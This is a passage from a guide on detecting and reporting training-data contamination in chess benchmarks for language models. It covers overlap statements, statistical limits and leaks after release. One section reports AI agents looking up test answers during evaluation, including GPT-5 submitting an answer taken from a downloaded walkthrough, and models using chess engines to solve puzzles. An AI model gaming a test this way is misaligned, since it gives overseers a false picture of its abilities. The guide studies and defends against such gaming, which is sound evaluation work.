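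| Engine games | Low in known openings, high after random ones | Medium to high | Low | Engine analysis | Prediction of human moves |
| Random legal play | Very high after the first few moves | Low | Very low | Engine analysis, after removing obvious captures | Most strategy |
| Random piece placement | Very high, except with few pieces | Very low | Very low | Engine analysis, after removing illegal and one-sided boards | Strategy and the use of normal chess patterns |
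| Rule variants | High if the variant is secret or absent from training | High for Chess960, low for Horde | Low to medium | An engine that supports the variant | Opening knowledge, and ordinary strategy if the goal changes |
| Generated puzzles | Uncertain without a search, and the ideas may be familiar | Medium | High to build a generator, then low | Engine analysis, with a check for artificial difficulty | Quiet play and choices between several good moves |
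| Live play | High after the opening | Depends on the opponent | High | The result, or engine analysis of each move | Performance on identical positions |

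## Reporting the checks and keeping the test set unseen after release

Readers need to know what a builder's overlap checks covered to judge how much of a model's score might come from memory. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 30 language models in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* and found that only nine developers had released their training data or published usable overlap figures. By their criteria, a usable report gives a figure for each test set, in enough detail to be meaningful, and describes the method clearly.

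### What a contamination statement contains

For a test made of game positions, the statement needs six entries. This one describes an invented test:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Corpora searched | All Lichess files of standard games up to October 2026, plus the puzzle and evaluation files downloaded on 5 November 2026 |
| Unit and key | Positions, compared by piece placement, side to move, castling rights and legal en passant square, including colour-swapped forms |
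| Dates | Positions generated on 2 November, search run on 8 November, test released on 20 November 2026 |
| Overlap found | 12 of 1,012 candidate positions (1.2%), 9 in the game files and 3 in the evaluation file |
| Items removed | All 12, leaving 1,000 |
| Not searched | The tested models' own training data, other websites, near duplicates |

The overlap before removal is worth reporting because every filtered set has zero overlap afterwards. It shows how often the source produces positions that are also in the training data, and how much the filter changed the test. If the builder keeps the matching items in the test set, as Ruoss and colleagues did in ChessBench, readers can use the overlap to calculate bounds on the score for unseen items.

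The statement should also say how many known positions the builder planted and how many of them the search found.

### The LLAMIA-Bench statement

In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) introduced LLAMIA-Bench, a set of six chess tasks that includes predicting human moves, estimating puzzle difficulty and writing commentary. They also trained a model for these tasks by connecting the language model Qwen3 to the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The paper's appendix has a section headed "Data Contamination Statement".

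According to the statement, no FEN in any test set occurs in the data for Stage 1 (connecting the engine to the language model), Stage 2 (reinforcement learning), or the base language model's supervised fine-tuning. Harini and colleagues collected the FENs from the first two stages and checked that none were in the test sets. They say they cannot verify the pretraining data of closed models. They report the unit they compared, the training stages, and what they could not check, which is more than many chess papers do.

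But the check the team describes doesn't cover the fine-tuning data. It is also unclear whether "fine-tuning data" means the data the team used or the data Alibaba used to make Qwen3. If it means Alibaba's data, the team would have to explain how it got access.

The statement also doesn't mention move counters, which could determine the result here. One part of the appendix traces the Stage 1 positions to the Lichess evaluation file, whose FENs lack counters, while the puzzle file's FENs include them. Comparing the FENs as plain text would find no matches even if every position were the same. Harini and colleagues may well have converted them to the same format first, but a reader cannot tell. The main text says the Stage 1 data came from the engine's games against itself, so the source of the positions is also uncertain.

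For the test of human move prediction, they argue that the test and training positions are separate because an earlier team had already separated the games. That doesn't follow, since different games share many opening positions.

They took the 100 games in their commentary test from a YouTube channel's least-viewed videos, hoping that fewer copies had reached training data. They fairly call this a heuristic and not a guarantee, since a little-watched video can still cover a famous game. In the statement, they give no dates and don't report how many positions they removed.

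### ChessArena and the number of possible positions

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had language models play chess against each other and tested them on separate positions and puzzles. They estimate that chess has 10⁴⁷ possible positions and argue that this "virtually eliminates data contamination concerns". In an appendix, they call the risk negligible for the same reason.

The argument doesn't work because real test and training positions come from the tiny fraction of possible positions that people and programs actually reach. If both sets were drawn at random from all possible positions, comparing 100,000 of each would produce about 10⁻³⁷ matches on average.

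Test positions can appear in training data no matter how many possible positions have never been played. The puzzles are the clearest example. Liu and colleagues picked 1,008 of them at random from the public Lichess file, so a developer who trained on that file also trained on the test puzzles and their answers.

Openings are another problem, as Liu and colleagues' filter shows. They collected 79,441 different positions from ChessArena games and removed the 28% that were already in their own models' training data, leaving 57,511. This percentage cannot be used to estimate the overlap with a commercial model's data, because some of the team's training data also came from ChessArena games. But random draws would have produced no matches. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that opening positions often repeat, and 241 of the 1,000 positions in their move-selection test come from the early part of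 a game.

They kept the test positions out of their own training data, including the data for reinforcement learning. They describe no check for training overlap in the closed models they rank.

Contamination may still have had little effect on the puzzle scores. OpenAI's o3 solved 55.6% of the puzzles, but the other language models all solved less than 15%, so having the solutions in a public file cannot have helped most of them much. These low scores are better evidence of a small effect than the number of possible positions is, although we can learn little from them about o3.

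### Wording the result of a partial search

Sometimes a tester can check only a sample of the items, for example when each one needs a manual web search. Even if the sample contains no matches, the remaining items may. If a fraction *p* of all the items match, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

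| Items checked, with no matches | Upper limit for the overlap |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

A tester who finds no matches for 300 items can report an overlap of under 1%. One match would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the tester chose the items at random and independently. If the 300 positions come from only 30 games, they may give little more information than 30 independent items, and the limit could be close to 10%. The rule also assumes that the search finds every match. If it finds only 80%, the limit for 300 items rises to about 1.25%. The tester can use the same rule to estimate the miss rate. If the search finds all 300 planted positions, it probably misses fewer than 1% of positions like them.

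The limit applies only to the corpus the tester searched. Each puzzle's source game is in only one monthly Lichess file, so a search of 16 of the 162 files would miss most source games, however many puzzles the tester checked.

A careful report might read: "We searched the Lichess game files up to October 2026 for 300 of our 5,000 positions, chosen at random, and found no matches. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the 5,000 occur in those files. We could not search the tested models' training data." The claim that "less than 1% of the test is contaminated" would be wrong, because it extends the result to data nobody searched.

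If the tester has searched for all 5,000 positions, the report needs no limit for them and can give just the number of matches.

### How a clean test leaks after release

A contamination statement describes the test on a particular date. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways items can later reach training data. Developers may collect them from a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, or a provider may store the questions that testers send to its model and use them to train the next one. The second can happen even if the builder never publishes the test, because testing a commercial model through its provider's service requires sending the provider the questions.

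Published logs of models' answers can also expose test positions, as with Epoch AI's chess puzzles. Chess players can accidentally add a test position to the public evaluation file, for instance by checking a disputed answer on Lichess.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions, answers or both private to reduce contamination. Hiding only the answers protects test sets in many subjects, but it does little in chess, because anyone with the position can get the answer from Stockfish in seconds.

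If a developer also retrains the model on newer data and keeps the same name, the original statement no longer covers it. The tester should record the exact model version and the date of each run, and check the training cutoff again after every update.

### Looking up answers during the test

A model with web access can find a test answer that was never in its training data. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this with six sets of medical questions. On one of them, MedMCQA, the research agent Tongyi DeepResearch opened pages containing the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. Its tentative answers were right 19% of the time just before it opened such a page and 79% just after. Turns without an answer counted as wrong, which probably exaggerates the increase.

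A model that finds many answers online doesn't always score much higher. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another test set, MedQA. It scored 97% without web search, which left almost no room for improvement, and 99% with it. Wang and colleagues found that scores were inflated by up to 4% in their tests. They also found leaks in recently released sets, so a new test doesn't stay safe for long online.

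Limiting the agent to selected sources may not prevent leakage if the questions came from those sources. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search mostly curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found no answers to the MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a set made from PubMed articles. An agent that can search only Lichess would have the same advantage on a test of Lichess puzzles.

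CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found similar behaviour in its own tests of 40 cybersecurity challenges. GPT-5 used online solutions to solve challenges in three cases, and o3 did so in one. In one of the three, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough and submitted the answer from it.

Engine access is a bigger problem for chess tests than web search, because an engine can solve a position that has never been online. Harini and colleagues leave out the puzzle-solving score for GPT-5.1 with access to Leela Chess Zero, since the model could solve nearly every puzzle by passing on the engine's moves. A model that can run code may be able to install an engine, so turning off web search is not always enough.

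The safest option is to run the test in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no internet connection and no chess software. The drawback is that the score then measures only what the model can do alone, while people may use it with tools. If the test has to include tools, the tester should give every model the same ones and report the score separately. CAISI recommends stating the rules in the prompt and reviewing transcripts for cheating, with AI tools to help search them. This review requires complete transcripts, but Wang and colleagues note that commercial research agents return a summary and a list of links, without their full search history.

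### Private items, marker strings and fresh versions

*Private items* give the strongest protection against public leaks. In July 2026 the US standards institute, NIST (2026), launched a programme that tests models on unpublished data in an isolated environment. NIST is starting with three image-analysis tasks, none of them games.

The main drawback of keeping test items private, as with Epoch AI's secret game, is that outsiders cannot check the answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that everyone then has to trust one organisation's view of the test, unless it shares the items with a reliable third party. The builder can reduce this problem by publishing a sample and releasing the rest once the test is no longer in use. Publishing a hash of the private file at the start lets outsiders confirm later that nobody has changed it. Each run also makes the items less secure, because a provider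 may keep the positions.

*Marker strings*, also called canary strings, are easy to add. The builder puts a unique string of characters in every test file, and developers can then remove any document that contains it from their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on the test or on a page that quotes the string.

Marker strings work only if the developer cooperates and the file stays intact. The marker is lost when someone copies a FEN into a forum post or a program extracts only the positions. The source games in the Lichess archive never had a marker. Zhang and colleagues therefore see marker strings as a useful extra check on a developer's overlap figures.

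*Fresh versions* of the test set replace its positions before leaks build up. This is expensive in subjects where experts have to write each question, but a chess generator can produce a new set in hours. The builder should change only the random seed, which has to stay secret until the test is over, and keep the program, its settings and the engine version the same. Each version needs a number, a date and a changelog like the one Epoch AI now keeps for its chess puzzles.

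Scores from different versions of the test set are hard to compare because one version may be more difficult. Even if two versions are equally hard and have 100 positions each, the score of a model that solves half of them could easily differ by 14 points between versions. Using larger sets or running several models on both versions reduces this problem but requires more model calls.

Those extra runs can also reveal a leak. Zhang and colleagues recall that OpenAI initially reported no contamination in GPT-4's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. In a later check, the model solved all 10 of the pre-2021 problems tried but none of the more recent ones. The check was small, and the newer problems may have been harder.

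An older model can help rule out the second explanation. Suppose a model trained before version 1's release scores 50% on version 1 and 48% on version 2, while a newer model scores 70% and 58%. The older model's 2-point drop suggests that version 2 is only slightly harder. The newer model's drop is 10 points larger, which would then be evidence that it had trained on version 1. The margin of error on that 10-point difference is about ±6 points with 1,000 positions per version, but with 100 it would be about ±19, too wide to detect the leak.
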